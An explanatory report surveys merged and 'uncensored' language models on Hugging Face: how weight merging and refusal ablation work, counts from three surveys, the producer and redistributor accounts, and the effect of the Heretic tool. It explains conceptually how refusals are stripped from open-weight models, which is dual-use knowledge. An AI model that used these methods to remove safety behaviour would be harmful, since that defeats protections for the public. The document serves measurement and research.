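# Merged and Uncensored Models on Open Model Hubs: Numbers, Downloads and Lineage

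## What are merged and refusal-ablated models, and how are they published?

Merged and uncensored models are altered versions of publicly downloadable language models. A merged model has weights computed from those of two or more existing models, normally without further training. An uncensored model is one that its publisher describes as refusing fewer requests than the model it was made from, or none. Hobbyists and companies make both kinds and post them on model hubs, websites where anyone can publish and download model files. The largest hub, Hugging Face, reports that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

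### Weights, repositories and repackaged copies

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which is the fixed plan for combining those numbers with the user's text. Training sets the weights. Some developers publish them, as Meta has done with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen, Mistral AI with Mistral and Google with Gemma. People can run these open-weight models on their own machines and change the weights. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of general text, then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. Training an existing model further like this is called fine-tuning, and outsiders can do it too.

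A derivative is anything made by changing, combining or repackaging published models. Its parent is the model it comes from directly (a merge has at least two parents), and its lineage is the whole chain of parents and modifications.

A hub lists repositories, which are published entries that each contain weight files, some small configuration files and a description page called the model card. A repository works much like a code repository, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists versioning and a commit history among its features. For example, mergekit-community's merge *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* consists of two weight files totaling about 16 GB, a 1.13 kB model card, a 433-byte recipe for the merge and a few other small files. The same model can be in many repositories because other people convert it and upload it again, so the number of repositories differs from the number of models.

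Most of this re-uploading is done to make models smaller. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, more than the graphics memory of many home computers. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits, the same model shrinks to about 4 GB plus some overhead, loses some precision, and can run on devices with less memory and processing power, as IBM's *GGUF versus GGML* explains. GGUF is a common format for such files and holds the weights and the model's metadata in a single file, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF*. Developers traditionally build a model in another framework and then convert it to GGUF, as the format's specification, *GGUF*, notes.

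A repository that only compresses or converts an existing model is a repackaged copy. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of uncensored models on Hugging Face, distinguishes originals, published by whoever altered the model's refusals, from redistributions, published by whoever converted the result to GGUF or a similar format.

### Merging

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Take two models, A and B, with the same architecture, so that every weight in A has a counterpart at the same position in B. For each position the merged weight is

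w = a·wA + (1 − a)·wB

where a, a number between 0 and 1, is A's share of the mix. Suppose three of A's weights are 0.20, −0.50 and 0.90, and B's are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.70. An even mix (a = 0.5) gives 0.40, −0.20 and 0.80. With a = 0.75 the merge lies closer to A, at 0.30, −0.35 and 0.85. A real merge repeats this sum billions of times.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points usually doesn't produce a working model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the units inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Separately trained networks may therefore have similar features at different positions, and averaging them blends unrelated numbers. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor avoid this problem because fine-tuning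 moves the weights only a little and keeps the ancestor's arrangement.

Song and Zheng also state that an even average of two models has a loss (error) at most S·d²/8 above the mean loss of its parents, where d is the distance between the two lists of weights and S is a constant that limits how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change. Halving the distance therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. The bound limits how much worse the merged model can be, but does not guarantee any improvement, and Song and Zheng concede that theory does not yet explain why models with billions of parameters merge as well as they do. In practice, people merge models of the same family, size and generation, such as Llama derivatives with other Llama derivatives.

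Three other methods recur on the hubs. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the blended weights from shrinking. For example, the plain average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint (0.71, 0.71) has length 1. Task arithmetic subtracts the ancestor's weights from those of a fine-tuned model, scales the difference up or down, and adds it to another model with the same architecture. "Passthrough" stacks copied layers (a network's successive processing stages) without averaging them, producing a model of unusual size, such as the popular Goliath-120b.

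Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor and 0.60 and 0.45 in two fine-tuned models, so the differences from the ancestor are +0.10 and −0.05. Task arithmetic can add both differences to the ancestor at full strength, which gives 0.55, whereas averaging the two models applies each at half strength and gives 0.525. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tested it partly on models other people had uploaded. They found 427 compatible versions of the language model T5 on Hugging Face, added the differences to their own fine-tuned models, and kept whichever addition did best on held-out data. The average score on four language tasks rose slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6, without access to the data used to train the uploaded models.

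MergeKit made these methods usable by hobbyists. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an open-source library in which the user names the models, the method and the proportions in a short text file, without programming. Merging with the formulas above needs no training data, because they contain only weights and mixing shares. Some refined methods estimate each weight's importance from sample data, which people who merge strangers' models may not have. Merging also needs little computing power. MergeKit loads only the weights needed for the current step, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. According to the software's current page, Arcee's *mergekit*, 8 GB of graphics memory is enough to speed up the work.

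Goddard and colleagues tested the tool on a medical model, Meditron-7B, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which share an ancestor. The SLERP merge beat both parents on all six benchmarks, though sometimes narrowly. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 39.2%, against 38.4% for Meditron and 35.9% for the chat model. A merge by DARE-TIES, a variant of task arithmetic that discards part of the differences at random, scored below the better parent on all six. These results show how much the outcome depends on the method, but they are thin evidence that merging improves models in general, because they cover one pair of models and come from the tool's makers. A merge may also inherit high scores that are partly due to contamination, which occurs when a parent's training data includes benchmark questions or close copies of them.

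### Removing refusals

Refusal ablation, which hub users call "abliteration", edits a model's weights to suppress its tendency to refuse. It builds on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found one direction in that space on which refusal largely depends. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. Their online summary, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, explains that a simple change to the weights can have the same effect as erasing the direction. Joad, Hawasly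 and colleagues (2026) later found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, although steering a model along any of them shifted its overall readiness to refuse in nearly the same way. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a successfully jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful.

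People can also remove refusals by fine-tuning a model on examples that contain none. This needs training data and more computing power than ablation, and it can change the model's style or knowledge, depending on the examples. Merging a model with an uncensored one may carry over some of the uncensored model's behaviour. 10a Labs count ablation, fine-tuning and merging as "uncensoring" when someone uses them deliberately to strip refusals. Their definition does not cover the separate filters that a company may place around a model. A jailbreak prompt tricks a model into answering but does not change its weights, so there is no altered model to publish.

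The word "uncensored" on a repository can refer to any of several modifications, including ablation with Heretic, a tool that automates the process. The word is only the publisher's description, so researchers test a model's behavior by measuring its compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that it answers instead of refusing.

### One model in four repositories

This invented example shows what the hub records as users modify and republish a model. A company called Fellside releases Tarn-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The user quillon ablates its refusals. The user mossbank uses SLERP to merge quillon's version with a fiction-writing fine-tune of Tarn-8B by the user inkwell, and names the result Nightjar. The user packhouse then converts Nightjar to GGUF at eight levels of compression.

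| | Release | Ablated version | Merge | GGUF copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | fellside/Tarn-8B | quillon/Tarn-8B-abliterated | mossbank/Nightjar-8B | packhouse/Nightjar-8B-GGUF |
| Free-text tags | chat | abliterated, uncensored | mergekit, merge | gguf |
| base_model field | empty | fellside/Tarn-8B | quillon/Tarn-8B-abliterated, inkwell/Tarn-8B-Fiction | mossbank/Nightjar-8B |
| Relation to parent | none | finetune | merge | quantized |
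| Model card | long, by Fellside's staff | two sentences | generated by MergeKit | filled-in template |
| Licence | Fellside's own | Fellside's own | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Files that count as downloads | config.json | config.json | config.json | every GGUF file |

The uploader supplies nearly everything in the upper part of the table. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes the card as a text file that starts with a block of structured metadata, which holds the licence, the base_model field and any tags the uploader adds. Uploaders can fill in the card through a form or let their software write it. MergeKit, for instance, writes a basic card for each merge, which the user can edit, replace or upload unchanged. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that publishing a model does not require a card. Uploaders choose the licence from a menu of common ones or enter their own, so mossbank's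 choice of Apache 2.0 may not match Fellside's terms.

The base_model field takes the name of one parent, or a list of names for a merge. Unless the uploader sets the relation by hand, the hub infers it from this field as "finetune", "adapter" (a small set of extra weights to load on top of a model), "merge" or "quantized". Refusal ablation has no category of its own. Quillon's model is therefore listed under "finetune", alongside models that people have actually trained, and only its name and tags show that it was ablated. Mossbank's list of parents depends on the merge method. If mossbank had used task arithmetic, MergeKit would have added the original Tarn-8B as a third entry, because that method needs a base model to subtract.

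Nightjar's name no longer includes the word "abliterated", so searching repository names for that word finds quillon's model but misses mossbank's and packhouse's. Following the base_model entries from packhouse to mossbank to quillon leads to the ablated ancestor, but only if every uploader filled in the field, and many do not. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them through base_model, which lengthens these chains.

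The hub itself adds the creation date, the commit history, the download count and some tags. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected records for 1.86 million models through Hugging Face's public interface, including each model's identifier, downloads, likes, creation date and tags. Prefixes show what some tags record. For example, "base_model:finetune:" marks the link to a parent model, and "license:" marks the licence. Hugging Face began to track creation dates on 2 March 2022, so every older model carries that date.

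The hub counts downloads itself, but it counts requests for files. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a model may consist of many files, so the hub counts requests for one small file, by default config.json, that most software fetches along with the weights. Requests that only check whether the file exists also count. In a GGUF repository, requests for every GGUF file count. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the download figures the hub exports are not deduplicated by user. A person who downloads packhouse's whole repository therefore adds eight downloads to its counter, one for each level of compression, and a person who downloads the same file on three evenings adds three. None of these downloads appears on the counters of mossbank, quillon or Fellside.

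## How many merged and uncensored models are there?

Counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from about 6,500 to more than 15,000, out of roughly three million models in total. There are fewer counts of merged models, and the most reliable ones cover only merges that are also uncensored.

Researchers have counted uncensored models in three separate surveys. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 as of 1 July 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories in 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. A survey by 10a Labs, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, included 12,360 models. Two later figures come from non-research sources. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models had the tag "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article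 for the news site Transformer. The operators of an online catalogue of abliterated models report over 15,000 models by more than 3,600 authors.

| Count by | Period | How they found and sorted the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | up to 1 July 2025 | search terms, then a classifier that uses links between models and datasets | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | up to 9 September 2025 | search terms, then a filter by type of model | 8,608 |
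| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | search terms and crawls of 15 accounts, then GPT-5 | 12,360, including 178 datasets |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | three tags | more than 6,500 |

The hub as a whole is far larger. Hugging Face's own counter showed 2,977,069 models in mid-June 2026, and its current documentation gives the total as over 3 million. The company's mid-year analysis, as summarized in news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), covers 2.96 million public repositories. Without the 178 datasets, the 10a Labs count is 12,182 models, or about 0.4% of the June total. The share among language models must be higher, because the hub's total also includes image, speech and video models.

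Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives of the Qwen model family, according to Constellation Research. The total grew by roughly 180 to 210 repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, Qwen gains as many derivatives in about two months as the number of uncensored models 10a Labs found in 26 months.

### Gathering the candidates

Nobody can test every model on the hub. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one takes at least ten minutes, so installing all 700,000 models they report for June 2024 would take a single machine at least 13 years. All three searches therefore started from the words that uploaders use.

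Sokhansanj searched repository names, tags and model cards for 18 markers. Some, such as "uncensored", "decensor" and the stem "abliterat", leave little doubt. But the list also includes "roleplay", "unlock", "freed", "jailbreak" and "unsafe". A role-play model may refuse as often as its parent does, "unlock" is a common word in advertising, and "unsafe" can appear on the card of a model built to detect harmful requests. Sokhansanj then filtered the results by model type, removing embedding models, classifiers, speech recognizers and image generators and keeping ambiguous cases, but this step did not check whether anyone had changed a model's refusals.

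Lin and colleagues searched more broadly at this stage because they planned to sort the results afterwards. They found 15,732 language models by searching for fifteen terms, including "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd". Searches for the names of 41 mainstream models added 1,566, a directory of uncensored models added 352, and a set of web applications added 160. After removing duplicates, they had 17,104 models, along with 1,309 datasets mentioned on the models' pages.

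10a Labs searched with 43 terms that strongly suggest uncensoring and 12 that suggest it only in context, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts and searched the hub's datasets. This produced 17,727 candidates.

Keyword searches of model names miss models whose names don't show that they are merged or uncensored, such as the merge Nightjar and its GGUF copy in the previous section's invented example. A search that also covers tags and cards would find the merge because its ablated parent's name appears there, but would probably still miss the copy. Crawling whole accounts finds some such copies, but only in the accounts crawled. None of the three surveys measured how many uncensored models its search terms missed.

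### Sorting them

10a Labs used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to label each candidate as an original uncensored model, a compressed redistribution, a merge, a malicious dataset or a false positive. GPT-5 classified each candidate only once, and nobody compared its labels with human judgments. It rejected 30.3% of the candidates as false positives. The rest were 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed redistributions, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

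Lin and colleagues built a program, UFinder, to identify uncensored models even when their cards do not mention refusals. For example, the page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B does not state whether the model has any safeguards, but it lists a training dataset, toxic-dpo-v0.1, that is known to contain harmful content. A person who followed that link would infer that the model is uncensored, and UFinder automates this inference for thousands of models.

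UFinder treats every model and dataset as a point in a network. An arrow runs from each parent or dataset to whatever people made from it by fine-tuning, merging, compressing, abliterating or simply copying. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, then converts each point's description and listed origins into 4,096 numbers. A graph attention network, a kind of neural network designed for linked data, mixes these numbers along the arrows:

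h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

Here h(u) is the list of numbers for a neighbour u, W is a grid of learned weights that transforms the list, and α(v,u) is the share that u contributes to the new description of v. The shares add up to 1, and the network learns how to set them.

In a simplified example without W, each list is a single number between 0 (clearly censored) and 1 (clearly uncensored). A model with an uninformative card starts at 0.5, its parent at 0.9 and its training dataset at 1.0. If the model's own value has a share of 0.2, the parent's 0.3 and the dataset's 0.5, the model's new value is 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.50 = 0.87, so it now looks uncensored because of its parent and dataset. In the real program, a final layer turns the mixed numbers into probabilities for "censored" and "uncensored", and the model gets the label with the higher probability.

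To train UFinder, Lin and colleagues assembled 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 that were not uncensored, and 171 labelled datasets. UFinder then labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 candidates uncensored and rejected 32%, close to the share that GPT-5 rejected for 10a Labs. Sokhansanj did not check the 8,608 repositories in this way. If a third of them would also fail such a check, fewer than 6,000 would remain, though this estimate is rough because the three searches used different terms.

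### How far to trust the labels

Only Lin and colleagues measured their classifier's errors. They repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the labelled examples and tested it on the remaining fifth. For models, precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) was 98.85% and recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds) was 98.86%. On the same examples, accuracy was 74.18% for keyword matching, 85.43% for a Llama model that read and classified each page, and 86.95% for a simpler method that spreads labels along the network's links.

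These examples were easier to classify than most of the hub, though. The uncensored ones came from a directory of uncensored models or carried the tag "uncensored", while the censored ones came from companies and non-profit organizations whose pages describe safety training. Keyword matching had an average precision of 82.60%, and its recall equals its accuracy, as happens when recall is averaged over two groups of equal size. At least 866 of the 1,218 uncensored models carried the tag, so these figures work out only if keyword matching caught nearly all the uncensored models and also flagged about half of the safety-trained ones. This suggests that a simple word search overcounts. Because the uncensored examples were so plainly labeled, the 98.86% is also little guide to performance on models like ToxicHermes, whose pages don't mention that they are uncensored.

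Lin and colleagues partly addressed this with a second check, in which they put harmful questions to 84 models labelled uncensored and judged all 84 labels correct. The sample is not representative of the whole population, because they chose 12 models for each of four production methods and then added the parent models. They also describe some of UFinder's errors, such as labelling Meta's Llama-3.2-1B uncensored because its page includes a warning about risky output, and missing a model with "uncensored" in its name because it had neither a description nor any links.

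The 10a Labs count has no measured error rate, but GPT-5's mistakes would change the total much only if it wrongly accepted far more repositories than it wrongly rejected, or the reverse. If GPT-5 was wrong about 10% of the 12,360 repositories it accepted and 10% of the 5,367 it rejected, the corrected total would be 11,124 + 537 = 11,661, a drop of 6%. Repositories that the search missed could matter more, and checking the labels would not find them.

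### Copies

The three surveys' counts differ much less once repackaged copies are excluded. All three count repositories, and 10a Labs warns that a repository does not always hold a unique set of weights.

| | Models counted | Repackaged copies | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | 8,647 | 2,951 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | 4,609 (repositories with GGUF files) | 3,999 |
| 10a Labs | 12,182 | 8,164 | 4,018 |

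By this count, each survey found between 3,000 and 4,000 models that someone had altered rather than just converted. The agreement is partly luck, because Sokhansanj's remainder still includes copies in formats other than GGUF, and the 10a Labs survey ran half a year longer than the others but left out everything from before 2024. The remainders may also contain near-duplicates, such as two attempts by one person at ablating the same model. Still, the low thousands is a reasonable starting estimate for the number of different uncensored models.

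10a Labs state that people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, which is the number of copies divided by the number of originals. Some of the copies presumably derive from the 547 merges, and counting those merges with the originals lowers the average to 2.0.

Repository counts can also err in the other direction, because Sokhansanj counts each repository as one model however many compressed versions it holds.

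### Models that never learned to refuse

The surveys also define "uncensored" differently. 10a Labs counts only models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, while Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks proper safeguards, whatever the reason. Their list therefore includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI released without any moderation mechanism, and older models such as GPT-J and GPT-Neo, none of which had trained refusals to remove. It even includes two of Mistral AI's official instruction-tuned models.

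This wider definition explains an odd result in Lin and colleagues' history of the field, which reports that the first 36 uncensored models appeared on 2 March 2022. The hub gives that date to every model from before its records began, so these 36 were already on the hub by then.

The definition probably has a modest effect on the total. Most candidates came from searches for words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", and only 1,566 came from the search for mainstream names. Even if all 1,566 were unmodified base models and UFinder had labelled them uncensored, they would make up 13.5% of the 11,598. The definition matters far more for downloads, because base models are among the most popular files on the hub.

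A narrow definition lowers the count. Stokel-Walker's figure of 6,500 is about half the 10a Labs figure, although it is four months more recent. *Models page*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, lists "uncensored", "abliterated" and "heretic" as examples of unofficial tags, which appear only if a model's creator adds them. Someone who converts an uncensored model to GGUF may well leave them off. Repositories can also disappear from the hub, as happened after the 10a Labs data collection with an account that had 936 copies in the survey. Stokel-Walker does not explain the counting method, so it is unclear whether a model with two of the tags counts once or twice.

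The catalogue's operators use the word "abliterated" broadly. Their figure of more than 15,000 includes models uncensored by fine-tuning, as well as every repackaged and quantized version. It is therefore best compared with the 12,182 models of all classes in the 10a Labs survey, and the two figures are compatible if growth continued after March 2026. Neither has been independently checked.

### Growth

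All three surveys show strong growth, but their counts do not form one continuous series. Lin and colleagues count 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj dates the sharpest rise to the second half of 2024 and reports a slowdown by the summer of 2025, which the paper links to fewer notable new base models. 10a Labs then found a second surge. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the ablation tool Heretic was released in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

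Growth rates are only meaningful within one survey. In the 10a Labs survey, uploads including copies and merges peaked at between 879 and 1,077 models a month in early 2026. Lin and colleagues report 872 for March 2025. Comparing these figures would suggest almost no growth in a year, because Lin and colleagues used a wider definition and a wider search. Within the 10a Labs series, the output of originals nearly quadrupled.

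All these curves date repositories by publication but include only those still online on the day of collection. If people had deleted many older models by then, the counts for the early months are too low and growth looks steeper than it was.

The hub as a whole was also growing fast. AI World reports that the first million models took more than 1,000 days and the second million took 335. Sokhansanj puts the hub at over 2 million models in September 2025, so its net gain until June 2026 was at most about 106,000 models a month. The uncensored models added in the peak months of the 10a Labs survey were roughly 1% of that. Since uncensored models make up about 0.4% of all models on the hub, their share was probably rising in early 2026, though comparing peak months with an average exaggerates the increase.

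The mix of parent families has changed over time. Sokhansanj attributes 4,386 of the repositories to Llama, 1,096 to Qwen 2 and 429 to Qwen 3. The Llama figure may be somewhat too high, because Sokhansanj assigned families partly by architecture, and other developers have used Llama's architecture. Qwen's share of the uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and the share of Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. In the 10a Labs survey, models of Chinese origin went from 1% of new repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and have stayed between 43% and 51% since. Over the whole period they account for 38% of the repositories. Four fifths of those are Qwen models, which is close to 3,800 repositories, about the same as for Llama.

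### Merges

Lin and colleagues found 744 merges among their 11,598 uncensored models (6.4%), and 10a Labs found 547 among 12,360 repositories (4.4%). Part of the gap comes from the sorting rules. 10a Labs had GPT-5 assign each repository to a single class, whereas Lin and colleagues allowed a model to belong to several. Their totals for training or fine-tuning (1,620), abliteration (548), merging (744) and compression (8,647) therefore add up to 191 more than the 11,368 models whose method they could identify.

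Lin and colleagues trace 538 of the 744 to MergeKit and 42 to LazyMergeKit, a program derived from it, and found SLERP to be the most common method. Some merges are made in several stages. For example, SwallowMaid-8B-L3-SPPO-abliterated, a model for role-play and storytelling, combines six models, two of them uncensored, in three stages.

Both surveys understate how many repositories contain an uncensored merge, because they count a GGUF copy of a merge as a copy rather than as a merge. If people repackage merges about as often as other uncensored models, at 2.0 copies each, the 547 merges in the 10a Labs survey would have about 1,100 copies. About 1,650 repositories would then contain an uncensored merge.

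Merges of all kinds should be easier to count than uncensored models, because Hugging Face has both a "Merge" tag and a filter for models whose recorded relation to their parents is a merge. The two counts may differ, because an uploader can tag a model as a merge without naming its parents, and a GGUF copy of a merge may keep the tag while its recorded relation becomes "quantized". Counting by tag would then give the number of repositories that contain merged weights, while counting by relation would come closer to the number of merges.

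Existing statistics are little help in counting merged models. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the hub, breaks down the derivatives of 20 organizations' models by type. For Qwen it lists 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned models, 9,564 quantized models and 1,761 others. It lists no merges for any of the 20 organizations. That cannot be right, since 10a Labs found that uncensored merges most often involve Llama and Mistral models, and Meta, which makes Llama, is on the list. The four Qwen counts add up exactly to its total of 134,553, so the dataset either leaves merges out or counts them as another type.

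*Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) provides better data for counting merges, with hub-wide metadata up to March 2025 that include each model's recorded relation to its parents. A count would first require cleaning the relation field, which holds 11 different values instead of the four in the hub's own scheme. None of these sources gives a total for merges across the hub or a trend since 2024.

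### Are there tens of thousands?

No survey has found 20,000 uncensored models, the strict minimum for "tens of thousands." The evidence supports a total of somewhat more than 10,000 repositories by early 2026, and perhaps 15,000 or more since then. If uploads had continued at the peak rates of early 2026 for another nine months, with no deletions, the 10a Labs total would have reached between 20,000 and 22,000 by December. This projection is probably too high because it is based on the busiest months on record. Excluding copies, uncensored models number in the thousands.

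The phrase is plausible for merges but unproven. The 744 and 547 are minimum counts from searches for something else, so they don't set an upper limit on the number of ordinary merges.

The total number of merged and uncensored models is the number of uncensored models plus the number of merges, minus the overlap. With the 10a Labs figures, that is 12,182 + M − 547, where M is the number of merges on the hub. The total reaches 20,000, enough to support the claim of "tens of thousands of merged and uncensored models", if M is at least 8,365. That is likely because MergeKit makes merging easy, but these surveys don't give the total number of merges.

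## Who makes these models, and who copies them?

In its survey of uncensored models on Hugging Face, 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 "producers", accounts that made the original models, and at least 1,011 "redistributors", accounts that made compressed copies. Only 24% of the producers, about 253 accounts, also redistribute, so the two groups together include roughly 1,800 accounts. This total excludes people who only make ordinary merges.

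### Producers

About 640 producers, or 61%, published a single uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, an average of 49 each. That leaves about 390 accounts, which made about 1,750 models, or half of the total. Most uncensored models therefore come from accounts that have published more than one.

The busiest producers have little in common. Since January 2024, SicariusSicariiStuff has fine-tuned models on data without refusals. MuXodious used the ablation tool Heretic on 72 families of base models in 79 days. Huihui-ai has 192 originals, and 61% of its parent models come from Chinese developers.

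Huihui-ai also publishes on Ollama, a program for running models at home that has its own online registry. In the first half of 2026, its catalogue there had nearly 100 entries, including ablated versions of famous models such as DeepSeek-R1 and of obscure ones such as Lucie-7B, from the French company LINAGORA. It also had several merges of huihui-ai's own ablated models. For one entry, huihui-ai instead fine-tuned small Qwen models on 622 harmful instructions to make them refuse more.

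Some of the work is commercial. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from the creator of Dolphin, a long-running family of uncensored models. That creator belongs to both groups that 10a Labs distinguishes and has 1,566 repositories, which include compressed copies.

### Redistributors

Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 4,205 of the 8,164 copies, or 52%. The other thousand or so redistributors averaged about four each.

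| Account | Copies of uncensored models | Share of all copies | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | team that takes public requests |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | picked models by keywords such as "uncensored"; no longer on the hub |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | converts models of all kinds, more than 26,000 in total |
| mlx-community | 218 | 3% | about 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers |
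| tensorblock | 127 | 2% | three people with an automated conversion service |

Some of these accounts are connected. RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", and the RichardErkhov and mradermacher accounts together made 40% of the copies. Another team member, nicoboss, publishes ablated models, including versions of the Swiss model Apertus, according to a Hugging Face profile. 10a Labs saw no explicit coordination between redistributors and producers, but nicoboss takes part in both activities. Counting by account would hide this because nicoboss would be listed as a producer and mradermacher as a redistributor, so the true overlap between the groups is probably larger than 24%.

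*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an earlier survey, found a similar concentration. In September 2025, mradermacher held 1,593 of its 8,608 repositories (18.5%), and the 20 accounts with the most downloads held 54%. In the 10a Labs data, which run to March 2026, mradermacher's copies make up 24% of all models and ten accounts hold 45%. The searches differed too much to show whether mradermacher's share grew.

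The leading converters change over time. Sokhansanj describes TheBloke, an account that published many popular compressed models, as less active recently. Mradermacher has been active since January 2024, and the number of copies has kept growing.

### How a conversion account works

The *team mradermacher* profile on Hugging Face invites anyone to suggest models for compression. A request needs little more than a model's name. In May 2026, Tralalabs posted a request titled *Quant dis one plsss* that just named a small text model, HRM-Text-1B. The request page then held 2,448 discussions, somewhat fewer than the roughly 3,000 that 10a Labs reported.

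For example, in the February 2025 thread *To request a quant*, the user YOYO-AI linked to its own model and asked for a compressed version. A team member tried to add the model to the queue and found that the scheduler, which assigns jobs to the team's machines, had stopped responding almost an hour earlier. About two hours after the failure, the machines had run out of jobs. mradermacher closed the thread once the model was in the queue. Two of the machines are named nico1 and rich1, so nicoboss and RichardErkhov probably contribute hardware too.

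Replying to Dihelson in *Thank you very much, my friend !*, mradermacher described a group of old data-centre servers that do the conversions when they are otherwise idle. Someone in Switzerland lends a better machine for producing the "imatrix" data, which the software uses to decide which weights to store more precisely. The process is automated and runs day and night with little human work.

Neither request was for a model with "uncensored" in its name. Uncensored models go through the same queue as any others, and nobody in these exchanges discusses what a model will refuse. However, 10a Labs puts the uncensored share of mradermacher's output at 80%. That figure is doubtful, because the same column of the survey lists 6% for RichardErkhov, whose 364 uncensored copies are 1.4% of 26,000 models.

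Other converters are more selective. The owner of *EXL3 Quantization Requests*, a Hugging Face page for another compressed format, warns that whether a model gets converted depends on computing resources, feasibility, priority and the model's popularity. An account run this way will copy well-known models first and may never reach the rest.

### How many copies each original gets

Few producers are close to the average of 2.4 copies per original. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, or 9.4 each. The other 3,279 originals have 6,364 copies, an average of 1.9. The model that Venice.ai commissioned has 73 copies. A few dozen models with that many copies would account for a large part of the total, which means many originals must have one copy or none, though 10a Labs does not publish the full distribution.

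The ratio also depends on the dates of the survey. A copy from 2024 counts even if its original is from 2023 and falls outside the survey, which raises the average number of copies per original. Originals from February 2026 lower the average because they count even though redistributors had only weeks to copy them. A surge of new originals just before the cutoff makes this second effect more important.

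That surge came mainly from one piece of software.

### What Heretic changed

Before Heretic, removing refusals took some technical knowledge. 10a Labs found no originals made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's output. Heretic's share was 54% in the first quarter of 2026. Total output rose from about 89 originals a month before Heretic's release to about 338 after it.

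If Heretic's share was about 54% throughout the later period, people made roughly 183 models a month with the tool and 155 without it. The monthly total rose by 249, so Heretic models would account for roughly 73% of the rise and other models for 27%.

| Originals per month | With Heretic | Without Heretic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to October 2025 | 0 | 89 | 89 |
| November 2025 | 132 | 106 | 238 |
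| November 2025 to early March 2026 | about 183 | about 155 | 338 |

The 73% could overstate or understate Heretic's effect. Some people who used Heretic would otherwise have ablated the same models by older means, so their output is not additional. Some models in the "without" column may be unlabelled Heretic models. Over the whole survey, 21% of originals carry no sign of the technique used, and another 17% are recognizably ablated but name no tool. If those proportions also held after November, most of the 155 models a month could have been made with any tool.

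The average of 89 is also a weak baseline because it covers almost two years in which output changed, and the level just before Heretic may have been higher. People made 106 models without the tool in November, so unless many of them switched to Heretic at once, the level in the autumn of 2025 was not far above 100. A jump from about 100 to 238 in the month of Heretic's release is hard to explain without the tool.

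New base models are the obvious alternative explanation, since each gives producers something new to modify. Sokhansanj found that growth accelerated after the release of Llama 2 in mid-2023 and again after Mistral's first models that autumn. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open model adoption. This was far too late to cause the jump in November, but it may have added to output in the last weeks of the survey. Output without Heretic rose after November, from 106 to an average of about 155 across the whole period, which is consistent with such an effect.

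For MuXodious, by contrast, Heretic made it practical to work through a backlog of existing models. The account covered 72 families in 79 days, and few of them can have been new. Of its parent models, 83% are Western. 10a Labs does not report the number of Heretic models by the age of their parents, which would show how common this was.

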